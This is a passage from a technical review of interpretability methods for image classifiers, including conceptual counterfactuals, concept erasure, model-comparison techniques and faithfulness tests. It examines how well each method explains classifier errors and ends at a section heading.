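Abid and colleagues found no published code for CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method, so they adapted its algorithm, and their result may understate how well the original works. Testing concepts one at a time worked almost as well as the full optimisation, except in a few cases such as dogs with chairs, where it succeeded on 36 percent of the pictures, compared with 98 percent for the full method.

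The low score on the control classifier shows that CCE doesn't name snow for every dog. The control's results across the 20 scenarios average 0.07, not the 0.04 given in the summary, but nearly all of that average comes from three scenarios. For birds, CCE named water in 66 percent of the control's errors. The control may really have associated birds with water, since ordinary bird pictures often contain some.

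CCE still found the planted concept in most scenarios when only about 20 percent of the class's training pictures contained it. Abid and colleagues also tested CCE with the correct concept removed from the concept list. For dogs with beds, it then favoured "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard", which hint helpfully at the missing concept. For elephants with buildings, it favoured "horse", "cow", "pedestal", "car" and "bucket", and few people would guess the missing concept from these. An incomplete list therefore still produces an explanation that looks confident, as it does in the weight fit.

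These classifiers were also an easy case. Abid and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the planted correlation could exist only in the linear head, directly after the features that CCE changes. A classifier that learned the same shortcut in its earlier layers might have no separate direction for snow in those features.

The medical examples are less controlled. A skin-disease classifier was trained on 259 pictures of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin and only 24 on dark skin. In 23 of 24 errors on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts CCE ranked highest for removal. For a chest X-ray classifier trained only on frontal views, CCE picked "lateral view" in all 150 errors on side views. Both results match known gaps in the training data, and clinicians found them reasonable. But CCE also suggested "water" and "ashcan"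 for skin pictures. Abid and colleagues explain that these concept directions may resemble skin textures that have no concept of their own, and advise users to discard such suggestions. A user who discards every odd suggestion will be left with plausible explanations, but may also discard a real shortcut that happens to look strange.

### A correction is not a cause

DECIDER takes an attribute model that predicts correctly and changes its weights until it reproduces the classifier's error. CCE instead keeps the classifier's weights fixed and changes the features until the wrong prediction becomes correct. CCE needs the correct label and full access to the classifier, but its results describe how the classifier itself responds to those changes.

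CCE and DECIDER also treat neglect differently. In DECIDER, a large change means that the classifier neglected an attribute. In CCE, if the classifier's head ignores whiskers, adding them to the features does nothing, so they get a weight of zero. A large weight instead shows that the head does use whiskers, but this picture's features contained too little of them, perhaps because the whiskers were faint or the encoder missed them.

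A concept that corrects an error may not have caused it. In the elephant scenario, the classifier recognised 82 percent of elephants with buildings and 72 percent of those without, which is 9 and 14 errors on the 50 pictures of each kind. If missing buildings caused only the additional errors, they account for about 5 of the 14, yet CCE ranked "building" in the top three for every error it examined. The samples are small, but the gap between about a third of the errors and all of them is too large to ignore. The head had learned to treat buildings as evidence for elephants, so adding the concept helps correct an error regardless of its cause. CCE's success in these experiments shows that it finds concepts the classifier has learned to rely on, but not that those concepts explain a particular error.

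### Smallest sets that keep or change a prediction

CCE returns one mixture of concepts, though many others may work too. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tries to list the alternatives by erasing concepts from the task classifier's features. It looks for two kinds of set. Keeping the concepts in a sufficient set, which the paper calls "abductive", preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts are erased. Erasing only the concepts in a contrastive set changes the prediction. Both kinds must be minimal, meaning they contain no smaller set that also works.

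Suppose a classifier outputs "cat" if it finds whiskers, or if it finds both pointed ears and fur. For a picture with all three, the minimal sufficient sets are {whiskers} and {ears, fur}. The minimal contrastive sets are {whiskers, ears} and {whiskers, fur}. Erasing any single concept leaves the output unchanged, so someone who tested one concept at a time would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses none of them.

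With 300 concepts, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, and proving that one set is sufficient means checking every way of erasing the others. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if a picture keeps its original label with some concepts erased, restoring one of them never changes that label. They can then prove that a set is sufficient with a single check, by erasing every concept outside it. If the label stays the same, erasing only some of those concepts won't change it either.

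They search in three ways. The first tries every set of one or two concepts. The second uses the fact that, for a monotonic head, each sufficient set shares at least one concept with each contrastive set, as in the cat example, so the sets already found narrow the search. The third tests sets found for one picture on the other pictures in a group, such as all the trucks the classifier gets wrong.

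The assumption is often false. The researchers took common sufficient sets, restored up to ten random concepts one at a time and counted how often the label stayed the same. The rate ranged from 99.1 percent, for a VGG19 classifier that labelled lakes as pasture, to 52.5 percent, for a ResNet18 that labelled rivers as annual crops. They argue that the assumption holds in the great majority of cases near the starting point, and that they deliberately tested the hardest region, where most concepts are missing. Their argument is reasonable for most of the groups they tested, but not for the rivers, where almost half the checks failed and a set reported as sufficient may no longer be sufficient when other concepts return.

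For contrastive sets, Canizales and colleagues prove that their simplified definition gives the same minimal sets without the assumption. Their search can still miss these sets because it shrinks a large set by trying to drop one concept at a time. Suppose that erasing whiskers, ears and fur together changes the label, erasing any two doesn't, and erasing whiskers alone does. Starting from all three, the search can't drop any of them, so it reports the full set as minimal. The search that starts with single concepts avoids this mistake but stops at sets of two.

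### Three ways to erase a concept

For a classifier other than CLIP, each test takes the image's features into CLIP's space through a learned map, erases the chosen concepts there, brings the result back through a second learned map, and runs the classifier's head on it. Canizales and colleagues compare three ways of erasing the concepts.

Orthogonal projection, their own method, makes the smallest change to the embedding that gives every erased concept a score of zero and leaves the scores of the others as they were. If the columns of C are the concept vectors, *e* is the original embedding and *s* lists the desired scores, the result is

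$$r=e-C\,(C^{\top}C)^{+}\,(C^{\top}e-s)$$

The symbol + denotes the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when some concept vectors are linear combinations of others. If the concept vectors were all at right angles to each other, the operation would subtract the embedding's components along the erased concepts.

Sparse decomposition comes from SPLiCE (Bhalla and colleagues, 2024). It approximates the embedding as a sum of a few concept vectors with nonnegative weights, then sets the erased concepts' weights to zero and adds up the rest. The approximation loses any information that the concept vocabulary doesn't cover. For VGG19, this loss alone changed the predictions so often that the researchers dropped the method.

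LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) uses embeddings labelled for the presence or absence of a concept to learn an affine transformation. The transformation is the smallest change that gives the embeddings zero covariance with the label, so no linear classifier can detect the concept better than by guessing. This guarantee holds for the data as a whole, not for the score of an individual picture, and a nonlinear classifier might still detect the concept. LEACE must also be recalculated for each combination of concepts. With the search that jumps between sets, LEACE often ran past a ten-hour limit, while orthogonal projection took five to ten minutes for 700 pictures.

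### What the searches found

The experiments used CLIP itself, ResNet18 and VGG19 as classifiers on RIVAL10 and EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures in ten land-use classes. The vocabularies held 150 to 300 common words, chosen for how strongly the pictures activate them. Only pictures whose predicted label changed when the researchers erased the whole vocabulary were eligible, so the results leave out pictures that the vocabulary can't explain at all.

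A single picture can have many explanations. For lakes that VGG19 labelled as pasture, one search found an average of more than 10,000 minimal sufficient sets per picture. But in the four groups of pictures in the main results, five or fewer sets were enough to explain every picture under at least one erasure method. Short sets also applied to more pictures than long ones.

For cars that ResNet18 recognised, keeping "taxi" alone was enough in 86 percent of the pictures, and keeping the absence of "flight" was enough in 88 percent. Absence can matter because Canizales and colleagues subtract the average embedding first, so a score of zero is roughly the average for the dataset. A car scores below average on "flight", and erasing the concept raises that score to average.

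The repairs concern pictures that a classifier mislabels. Among trucks that ResNet18 mislabelled, erasing "taxi" by orthogonal projection changed the label in 55 percent of cases, erasing "van" with sparse decomposition in 65 percent, and erasing "civic", presumably the car model, with LEACE in 75 percent. These trucks seem to have looked too much like smaller vehicles. The researchers' notation treats all the wrong labels for trucks as one, "not truck", so any change is a correction. For deer that VGG19 labelled "car", the definition of a repair requires only that the label stop being "car", so the new label could also be wrong, such as "frog". Erasing any one of "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" changed the label of every such deer, but the percentages for this group are all multiples of 20, which suggests that it had only about five pictures.

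Other explanations are hard to take literally. For fields of annual crops, "plate" was sufficient in 99 percent of the pictures with ResNet18, and "modest" in 96 percent with VGG19. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as a sign that a classifier relies on spurious features, but they concede that VGG19's irrelevant concepts may come from a poor map to CLIP. A satellite picture can't show modesty. The direction for "modest" probably overlaps with a colour or texture that the classifier uses, so the direction matters to the classification but has the wrong name.

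### How erasure goes wrong

Related concepts are hard to remove separately. Suppose "thin whiskers" is the vector (1, 0), "cat face" is (0.6, 0.8) and a picture's embedding is (0.5, 0.2). The picture scores 0.50 for "thin whiskers" and 0.46 for "cat face". Subtracting the whisker component leaves (0, 0.2), which lowers the "cat face" score to 0.16. If the label then changes, the lower "cat face" score may be the reason.

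Orthogonal projection prevents this by moving the embedding to (0, 0.575), where the whisker score is zero and the cat-face score is still 0.46. Keeping the cat-face score at 0.46 nearly triples the second coordinate. If two concept vectors have a cosine of ρ, erasing one and preserving the other moves the embedding 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as far as simple subtraction does. This factor is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9, the threshold above which Canizales and colleagues drop one of two words from the vocabulary. A method can therefore either damage neighbouring concepts or move the embedding further to protect them.

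Large changes can produce features that no picture would, and a classifier's behaviour on such out-of-distribution features is weak evidence of how it handles real ones. The search for sufficient sets is especially prone to this problem. To show that "taxi" alone is enough, it has to erase the other 299 words of ResNet18's vocabulary from a 512-dimensional embedding.

Mapping features into CLIP's space and back changes them even when nothing is erased. VGG19 has 4,096 features and CLIP's embedding has 512 numbers, so the returned features can vary in at most 512 directions. Canizales and colleagues measured the loss with probes, linear models trained to output 1 for pictures that show a concept and 0 for others. For one set of pictures, the round trip alone lowered the score for "horns" from 0.77 to 0.65 in ResNet18 and from 0.99 to 0.44 in VGG19, while the score for "wings" rose from 0.00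 to 0.33 in VGG19. They describe these pictures as having wings but no horns, which doesn't fit the scores, so the labels may be swapped. A simple improvement would be to run the round trip twice, with and without the erasure, and add only the difference to the original features, which would preserve the part that the maps lose.

Their checks also led them to reject mathematically inverting the first map to return from CLIP's space. When they erased "wheels" and used this inverse, the probe's score for wheels rose from 0.93 to 10.61, when it should have fallen. They instead learned a second map from data, which was much more stable. With the learned map, however, erasing "wheels" lowered the score only from 0.92 to 0.79, and erasing the unrelated concept "ears" lowered it to 0.84. The researchers count the erasure as successful because the score fell, although by the probe's measure most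 of the wheel information remained.

If erasure is incomplete, the head can go on using traces of the erased concepts, and a small set of concepts looks sufficient when it isn't. If the altered features are far enough out of distribution to change the label by themselves, a concept looks necessary when it isn't. One control for the second problem is to move the features equally far in random directions and count how often the label changes. Another is to measure how far the altered features lie from those of the nearest real image. It also helps to compare erasure methods. For cars, the most common contrastive set was "wheel" with the absence of "barrier" under LEACE, but "civic" under sparse decomposition, so the explanation depends at least partly on the erasure method.

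Canizales and colleagues also tested their explanations on the pictures themselves. They used an image-editing model to remove the concepts in a contrastive set, for example by replacing the sea under a ship with grass and deleting its freight. The label should have changed if the classifier needed those concepts, but it stayed the same in 96 percent of the edited pictures. The encoders' embeddings of the edited pictures still scored positively for the removed concepts, and the researchers conclude that encoders infer a concept from its context even when its pixels are gone.

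The scores are consistent with that reply, but also with a less favourable explanation, that the direction named "sea" responds mainly to ships. Erasing it would then change the label by removing part of the representation of the ship. Testing the direction on pictures of open sea without ships, and of ships in dry dock, would help to distinguish these explanations. Either way, the head's dependence on the "sea" direction doesn't show that the classifier needs water in the picture.

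## Other ways to name what two models do differently

Conceptual counterfactuals and concept erasure change a classifier's features and record how its output changes. Other methods make no changes and instead compare two models' outputs, how the models arrange pictures internally, or the pictures that one of them gets wrong. They describe the differences in words or example images. These comparisons give weaker evidence of a cause than interventions do, but some need only recorded outputs. Several also avoid the main flaw of the KL fit, which is that it ranks the attributes for a single picture by the attribute model's own scores.

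### Imitating the classifier with labelled attributes

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, also try to reproduce a classifier's output from named attributes, but they replace similarity scores with labels that people assigned. Annotators had marked which attributes each picture shows. A linear model then learns to predict, from those yes-or-no labels alone, the class that the task classifier outputs. A second step adds whatever the attributes miss:

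$$\min_{W}\ \sum_n \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat y_n,\,W^{\top}a_n\big)+\lambda\|W\|_1, \qquad \min_{U,V}\ \sum_n \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat y_n,\,W^{\top}a_n+V^{\top}U h_n\big)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, ŷ_n is the class the classifier outputs for picture *n*, a_n lists the attribute labels and h_n holds the classifier's features. The L1 penalty keeps the number of attributes small. U compresses the features to a few numbers, and V turns those into class scores. W stays fixed in the second step because, if both parts trained together, the fit could copy the classifier's own head and ignore the attributes.

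Ramaswamy and colleagues used 112 labelled objects and parts to explain a ResNet18 that classifies scenes. When the classifier only had to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7 percent of its outputs. A linear model on the classifier's own features reproduced 97.7 percent on the same dataset, and they treat this as the upper limit. With 16 scene categories, 29 attributes reproduced only 46.2 percent, against a limit of 78.0 percent. Adding eight unlabelled directions from the feature space raised this to over 75 percent. Some of those directions looked nameable, such as one that responded most to castle-like buildings, and a researcher could label them and add them to the list of attributes.

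The 46.2 percent is an average over very uneven results. The attributes reproduced 99.0 percent of the classifier's "home/hotel" outputs but none of its outputs in seven other categories. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that homes and hotels are so common in the data.

If a classifier errs on 4 percent of pictures, an explanation that matches its output on 95.7 percent of them could fail to reproduce any of the errors. As with the completeness score, researchers should measure agreement on the misclassified pictures separately.

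An experiment on birds bears directly on PIM, DECIDER's attribute model. It tested a concept bottleneck model, a network with a layer whose units each predict one human-labelled attribute, from which the network then predicts the class. An explanation based on the true attribute labels reproduced only 29.4 percent of this model's outputs, although the model classifies birds using its predictions of those attributes. The figure for an ordinary ResNet18 was 26.6 percent. For each bird species, the ten most important attributes in the bottleneck model and the ten most important in the explanation had only about two in common. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the attribute units also encode other information about the class. PIM's score for an attribute such as "thin whiskers" could also encode such information.

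ELUDE is preferable to the KL fit when attribute labels exist and the question is about a classifier's general behaviour. Its "whiskers" column records what annotators saw, so the attribute's meaning is clear, though its weight can still reflect a correlated attribute that nobody labelled. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against presenting a model as interpretable just because the unlabelled remainder is small. In 2026, Kůr and colleagues defined a more general measure of such a remainder, the model completeness error.

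### Fitting a second model to the true outcomes

A model that faithfully imitates a classifier shows how the classifier weighs attributes but not which weights are wrong. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem for risk scores in lending and criminal justice by fitting two transparent models to the same records. The mimic model predicts the black box's score, and the outcome model predicts what happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Each model is a sum of one learned curve per feature, sometimes with terms for pairs of features. Subtracting the outcome model's curve for a feature from the mimic model's curve shows where the black box assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support.

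Before the subtraction, a calibration step puts scores and outcomes on the same scale, so that a harmless stretching of the score doesn't look like a disagreement. Repeated fits on resampled data then give a confidence interval for each difference. The researchers need only a file of the black box's past scores and never have to query it.

Two tests had known answers. The first used a published formula that scores police stops with weights of 3, 1 and 1. The mimic model recovered those weights and gave zero to the remaining features. The second used a Chicago police score. The data contained 16 features, and the police say they used eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex.

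For COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, the mimic and outcome models agreed on the effect of prior offences but differed on race. The mimic model assigned African Americans more risk, and white defendants less, than the recorded outcomes supported. Tan and colleagues add that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination. The mimic model also reproduced the COMPAS scores poorly, with a typical error of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and more flexible models did no better.

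They suspected that the black box used a feature missing from the data, and tested for one. If such a feature also predicts the outcome, both transparent models should go wrong on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. This test would miss the nuisance attributes that matter most in image classification, because a background that influences the classifier but is unrelated to the true label in the test pictures would increase only the mimic model's errors.

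The approach carries over to pictures if attribute labels or scores take the place of the recorded features. Suppose each attribute counts +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the two fits give these invented weights towards "cat":

| Attribute | Mimic of the classifier | Model of the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Whiskers | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Sofa | 1.5 | 0.1 |

For a cat on a lawn with visible ears and whiskers, the mimic's logit is 1.0 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which gives a cat probability of 0.43. The label model's logit is 1.1 + 1.4 − 0.1 = 2.4, which gives a probability of 0.92. The logits differ by 2.7, of which the sofa accounts for 1.4, the whiskers for 1.2 and the ears for 0.1. A KL fit could not show the sofa's share if the sofa were not on its list of concepts.

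The pictures must include many that the classifier gets wrong. On the training set, where the classifier's outputs and the true labels nearly coincide, the two models would be almost the same. Even with good data, each difference has several possible explanations, as Tan and colleagues stress. Too few examples of young defendants, a missing feature or a black box with too simple a form could each produce the gap they found at ages 18 and 19. Given several hundred labelled pictures, this comparison is usually better than the KL fit, because it uses a model fitted to the labels instead of relying on the questionable assumption that PIM weighs attributes properly.

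### Descriptions by a language model

Readers still have to interpret two fitted curves, whereas *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) has a language model write the comparison. The model receives a sample of table rows with two classifiers' outputs and describes the feature ranges where the classifiers differ. A second language model then receives the description, new rows and one classifier's outputs, and predicts the other's. Its accuracy on rows where the classifiers disagree measures how well the description captures their differences, and its accuracy on the remaining rows measures how well the description captures their agreement.

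The tests used pairs of simple classifiers with nearly equal accuracy and three small datasets, on blood donation, diabetes and cars. For decision trees that disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of the blood-donation rows, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best describer, scoring 0.70 on disagreements and 0.83 on agreements. Adding the trees' rules to its input raised these scores to 0.75 and 0.94.

Doda and colleagues emphasise an overall accuracy of up to 80 percent for such pairs and compare their results with random guessing. A stronger baseline is to copy the outputs that the second language model already has, which would be right on 75 to 80 percent of the rows without any description. On the car data, Gemini's 0.58 and 0.71 amount to roughly 68 percent overall, which is worse than copying. But copying gets every disagreement wrong, so the descriptions do contain information. With the trees' rules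 included, overall accuracy is about 90 percent, clearly better than copying.

For image classifiers, the table could hold attribute labels or scores with one row per picture, but Doda and colleagues did not try this. VERBA suits an early stage, when someone has two sets of predictions and no idea what to look for. Its descriptions can mention combinations, such as faint whiskers on a dark background, that separate attribute weights can't express. The prediction test checks only whether a description helps predict outputs, so in the earlier example of the sofa and the lawn, a false description in terms of whiskers would get a perfect score.

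### Concepts that one model lacks

Researchers have long compared networks by their internal features, usually with a single number for how similar two layers are. Two methods from 2025 try to show what the difference consists of. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, introduced RSVC, which works on one class at a time:

1. Collect the pictures that either model assigns to the class, cut them into patches and store both models' features for every patch.
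2. Factorise each model's feature table into ten concepts. Each concept is a direction in feature space, with a coefficient for how strongly each patch shows it.
3. For each concept of model 1, train a sparse linear regression to predict its coefficients from model 2's features.
4. Correlate the predicted with the actual coefficients. A value near 1 means that model 2's features contain the concept, and a value near 0 that a linear model can't find it there.
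5. Look at the patches where the prediction was much too low or too high, which show what model 2 misses or confuses.

The controlled test used two ResNet-18 networks trained on bird photographs, some with a pink square pasted onto them. For one network, the square appeared on 70 percent of the pictures of the common eider, a duck. For the other, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it did not help predict the species. In the test pictures, every common eider had the square. The second network's features predicted the first network's pink-square concept with a correlation of about 0.0, but they predicted two other eider concepts well. Both networks classified about 34 percent of the test pictures correctly, so overall accuracy did not reveal the difference.

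RSVC needs no list of attributes, so it is useful when the KL fit leaves a large remaining divergence and nobody knows what the list is missing. But a person has to name each concept from a collage of patches. In one comparison, a ResNet-50 had a barbell concept that responded to hands lifting weights. A regression predicting this concept from a vision transformer's features responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that the transformer lacks a feature for hands lifting weights.

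The regression step could also test a premise of DECIDER's explanations, that the task classifier's features contain what PIM scores. A researcher could train a linear model to predict PIM's "thin whiskers" score from those features. If the model predicted poorly on new pictures, the features would probably lack what PIM scores, at least in a form a linear head can use. Accurate predictions would be weaker evidence, because the model could rely on correlated features, as a map to CLIP can.

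### Pictures that only one model groups together

When two models are very similar, concepts extracted separately from each can look identical and hide the models' differences. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) therefore compares the models before extracting any concepts. Its method, RDX, searches for pictures that are close together in model A's feature space but far apart in model B's.

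For each picture *i*, RDX ranks all the others by distance, once in each model. If picture *j* has rank a in model A and rank b in model B, the difference score is

$$G_{ij}=\tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{a-b}{\min(a,b)}\right)$$

where γ sets how quickly the score levels off. Dividing by the smaller rank gives priority to pictures that at least one model treats as close neighbours. A change from rank 1 to rank 101 gives a fraction of −100, while a change from 500 to 600 gives only −0.2. RDX then converts the scores into affinities, which are highest for pairs that only model A places close together, and divides the pictures into clusters with high affinity inside each cluster. It discards the cluster with the lowest average affinity and shows a grid of typical pictures from each of the others. Swapping A and B gives the groups that only model B forms.

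One experiment compared two training stages of a small network that classified handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. Its accuracy was 94 percent after the first pass through the data and 98 percent after the fifth. Concepts extracted separately from each stage gave almost the same pictures, because both stages represent the most typical digits similarly. RDX showed oddly written 3s, 5s and 8s that only the earlier stage placed close together, which is a plausible reason its accuracy was 4 points lower.

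The researchers also score explanations by the share of picture pairs in the grids that are closer together in the intended model than in the other. RDX scores higher than the older methods, but this is a weak result because it selects pictures for nearly the same property. The researchers advise against optimising the score, since grids with equal scores can show quite different things.

RDX works from unlabelled pictures and needs no training. It stores a distance for every pair of pictures, which limits how many it can handle; in the RDX paper it was run on at least 5,000. Someone could run it before choosing any attributes, to see how the task classifier and PIM organise cats differently and to find candidates for the attribute list.

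### When the difference has no effect

A difference in representation can leave every prediction unchanged. With 512 features, two classes and a linear head, the probabilities depend on only one direction in feature space. Two feature vectors that differ only in the 511 directions perpendicular to it give the same probabilities.

RSVC tests this by replacing a concept's coefficients with those predicted from the other model, rebuilding the features and running the original head on them. Poor predictions changed the output probabilities only when the concept was important to the model's decisions.

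In the RDX experiments, Kondapaneni and colleagues used pictures of four kinds of maple to compare CLIP with a version trained further on wildlife photographs. Only the further-trained version had well-separated groups for red maples in autumn colours and for silver maples. Yet linear classifiers trained on either model's features did reasonably well on both groups, so this difference may not matter for telling the species apart. The difference on a third group, mostly young silver maples near rocks and water, did affect the results. The classifier trained on the further-trained version's features got eight of the nine pictures right, while the one trained on CLIP's got four. Nine pictures are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show that whether a difference matters has to be checked for each group.

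Conversely, two classifiers with identical features but different heads can disagree on many pictures, and neither RSVC's regression nor RDX would show any difference between them. Hu and colleagues attributed most of one classifier's ordinary errors to its head, so these methods could miss a lot in practice.

### Where the errors fall

A simpler approach is to look for what the classifier's errors have in common, without using its internals. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) use CLIP to embed labelled pictures that the classifier didn't train on. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine to separate the pictures the classifier got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the failure direction. They avoid the classifier's own features because the classifier may have memorised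 rare training pictures, which would give those pictures different features from similar new ones.

CLIP also supplies the words. If *r* is the embedding of a general caption such as "a photo of a person" and *c* that of a more specific one, then the score is

$$\frac{c-r}{\|c-r\|}\cdot v$$

where v is the failure direction. Subtracting *r* removes what every picture of the class has in common, so the score depends on the added detail, such as a moustache.

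In a test on CelebA, the classifier labeled faces as old or young, and the training data contained mostly older men and younger women. Older women and younger men made up 33 percent of the data but 89 percent of the pictures that the support vector machines flagged as errors. In a second test, Jain and colleagues removed much of one subclass from each of 20 broad classes, for example most of the beavers from the aquatic mammals. The method then ranked a list of subclass names, placing the depleted subclass first in 80 percent of the classes and in the top two in 95 percent.

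The CelebA classifier made errors because it had learned to use gender as a cue for age, and the other classifier because it had seen too few beavers. Failure directions identified the affected group in both cases, but not the cause. In another dataset, Jain and colleagues found that "white cats on grass" were a hard group. The classifier might rely on indoor backgrounds, white cats might be rare in its training data, or their whiskers might be hard to see against white fur.

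For some purposes, such as choosing further training pictures, the location is enough. Jain and colleagues found that adding the pictures that scored worst on the failure direction improved accuracy on the depleted subclasses more than adding random pictures or those with the lowest confidence. Failure directions are more useful than the KL fit for collecting better data when there are many labelled errors. They are risky when there are few, because in 512 dimensions a linear boundary can separate almost any 500 pictures into any two groups. The boundary's accuracy therefore has to be measured on held-out pictures.

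Later work let language models propose the descriptions and applied the idea to two models. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) introduced VisDiff, which compared the pictures that CLIP got right but a ResNet got wrong with the remaining pictures. The differences included text labels inside the picture, the angle of the object and the presence of people. This split would also work for pictures that PIM gets right and the task classifier gets wrong. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) uses a similar design with openly available models, but compares datasets rather than a classifier's errors. One model proposes differences from small samples, and a separate step ranks the proposals against the full sets.

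### Choosing between the methods

The choice of method depends mostly on what data and model access a researcher has. A researcher with only predictions and true labels can use failure directions to find a group of errors. If someone labels the relevant attributes, Distill-and-Compare can then suggest which ones the classifier weighs wrongly within that group. Access to features makes RSVC and RDX possible, but also allows interventions on the classifier, which give stronger evidence about causes.

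| Method | Data needed | Access needed | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL fit | Attribute list, trained attribute model, pictures | Output probabilities; PIM also needs early features | These weight changes make the attribute model match the classifier | Many weightings fit equally well, especially for one picture |
| ELUDE | Pictures with attribute labels | Predicted classes; features for the remainder | These attributes predict a given share of the classifier's outputs | High agreement can miss the errors |
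| Distill-and-Compare | Attributes or features, true outcomes | Recorded scores | The classifier weighs this attribute more or less than the outcomes support | Missing or correlated attributes distort the comparison |
| VERBA | Table of inputs with named features | Recorded outputs of both models | This description helps to predict one model's outputs from the other's | Tests cover only small tables and simple models |
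| RSVC | Unlabelled pictures | Features of both models; heads to test importance | A linear model can't find this concept in the other model's features | A person must name the concept |
| RDX | Unlabelled pictures | Features of both models | Only one model places these pictures close together | The difference may not affect predictions |
| Failure directions | Labelled pictures with many errors | Predicted classes | Errors are more common in pictures of this kind | Different causes give the same result |

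## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

Subramanyam and colleagues published no test of DECIDER's explanations, so anyone who wants to act on one has to test it first. Five tests are practical for image classifiers. From weakest to strongest, they check whether the fitted weights work on new pictures, whether the result holds after small changes to the setup, whether meaningless attributes would work as well, whether the method finds a deliberately planted bias, and whether changing an attribute changes the task classifier's output. If an explanation fails a test that takes little effort, there is no need to run the more demanding ones.

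### Fit on held-out pictures

The researcher fits the weights on one set of pictures, freezes them, and computes the KL divergence to the task classifier on held-out pictures. The researcher then compares the result with those of two simpler models. One leaves every attribute weight at 1, and the other adds just an intercept for each class, so it can represent only a general bias. If the attribute weights don't achieve a lower divergence than the intercepts on the held-out pictures, the explanation has no support.

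As with ELUDE, an explanation can fit well on average but poorly on the pictures that matter. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) audited four explanation methods on data from finance, health care, college admissions and criminal justice. Fidelity differed by up to 7 percent between demographic groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21 percent below the average. Balancing or reweighting the groups when training the explanation model reduced the gaps in some settings but didn't remove them.

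They also prove a result that is useful for Waterbirds. Write the explanation model's output as E = B + ε, where B is the black box's output and ε the error. Averaging within two groups and subtracting gives

$$(\bar E_1-\bar E_0)-(\bar B_1-\bar B_0)=\bar\varepsilon_1-\bar\varepsilon_0$$

Balagopalan and colleagues considered demographic groups, but the groups can also be pictures with water backgrounds and pictures with land backgrounds. Suppose the classifier's average probability for "water bird" is 0.40 higher on water backgrounds, in a test set where bird and background are unrelated. If the fitted model's average is 0.10 lower than the classifier's on water and 0.10 higher on land, the fitted model's difference between backgrounds is only 0.20. Its errors average to zero when the two groups are equally large, but it understates the classifier's dependence on the background by half.

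Short explanations need a further check, because readers see only the largest weights. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, kept only the five largest weights per class in four bird classifiers that predict species from named concepts. This changed 49, 81 and 98 percent of the predictions in the three classifiers that had no limit on the number of concepts, but 0.12 percent in their own, which they had trained to use about five concepts per class. An equivalent test for DECIDER would keep the reported weight changes, reset every other weight to 1 and check whether the error remains. In the earlier example with 50 attributes per class, lowering one attribute's weight from 1 to 0.914 moves the logit by only 0.05, but the fit needed a change of 3.6.

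If the concept scores come from the task classifier's own features, theory can limit how badly they fit. Kůr and colleagues consider an encoder that turns features into concept scores and a decoder that rebuilds the features from those scores. The reconstruction error (RE) is the root-mean-square distance between the original and rebuilt features. The fidelity error (FE) is the same measure for the outputs that the classifier's head gives on the two. They prove that

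$$\text{model completeness error}\ \le\ \text{FE}\ \le\ L\cdot\text{RE}$$

where L is the most by which the head can magnify a change in the features. For one class logit and a linear head, L is the length of the class's weight vector. With a length of 2 and a reconstruction error of 0.1, the logit error can't exceed 0.2. On a ResNet-50, the actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth one step earlier. New heads trained on the concept scores reduced the error by at most about 9 percent, so the decoder was already close to the best available.

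The bound doesn't cover DECIDER, whose attribute scores come from a second network with no decoder back to the classifier's features. Because the bound is an average, it can also hide a poorly fitted group. A good fit of any kind still doesn't show that the classifier uses the named attributes, as the sofa and lawn example illustrated.

### Stability under restarts and new wording

The stability test repeats the whole procedure, changing one thing at a time: the starting weights, the sample of pictures, the random seed of PIM's training, or the wording of the concept list. For the wording, "thin whiskers" might become "fine whiskers", or the language model can generate a new list from the same prompt. Because the new phrases have no exact counterparts in the old list, the comparison should use concept groups. If the leading group were picked at random from ten, two runs would have the same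 leading group one time in ten.

Many sets of weights can fit equally well, so runs often disagree, and this is a good reason to withhold an explanation. But runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to whether the explanation is faithful. For a single picture, restarts from equal weights always agree because the attribute model alone determines the ranking.

Swapping the classifier reveals this problem. The researcher keeps the attribute model and the pictures but fits the weights to a classifier that was trained on other data and makes different errors. The explanation should then change. If "thin whiskers" still ranks first, the explanation describes the attribute model rather than the classifier. Even an explanation that is stable across runs and changes after the swap may be wrong, because a whisker score that always depends on the background will cause the same error in every run.

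### Random attributes

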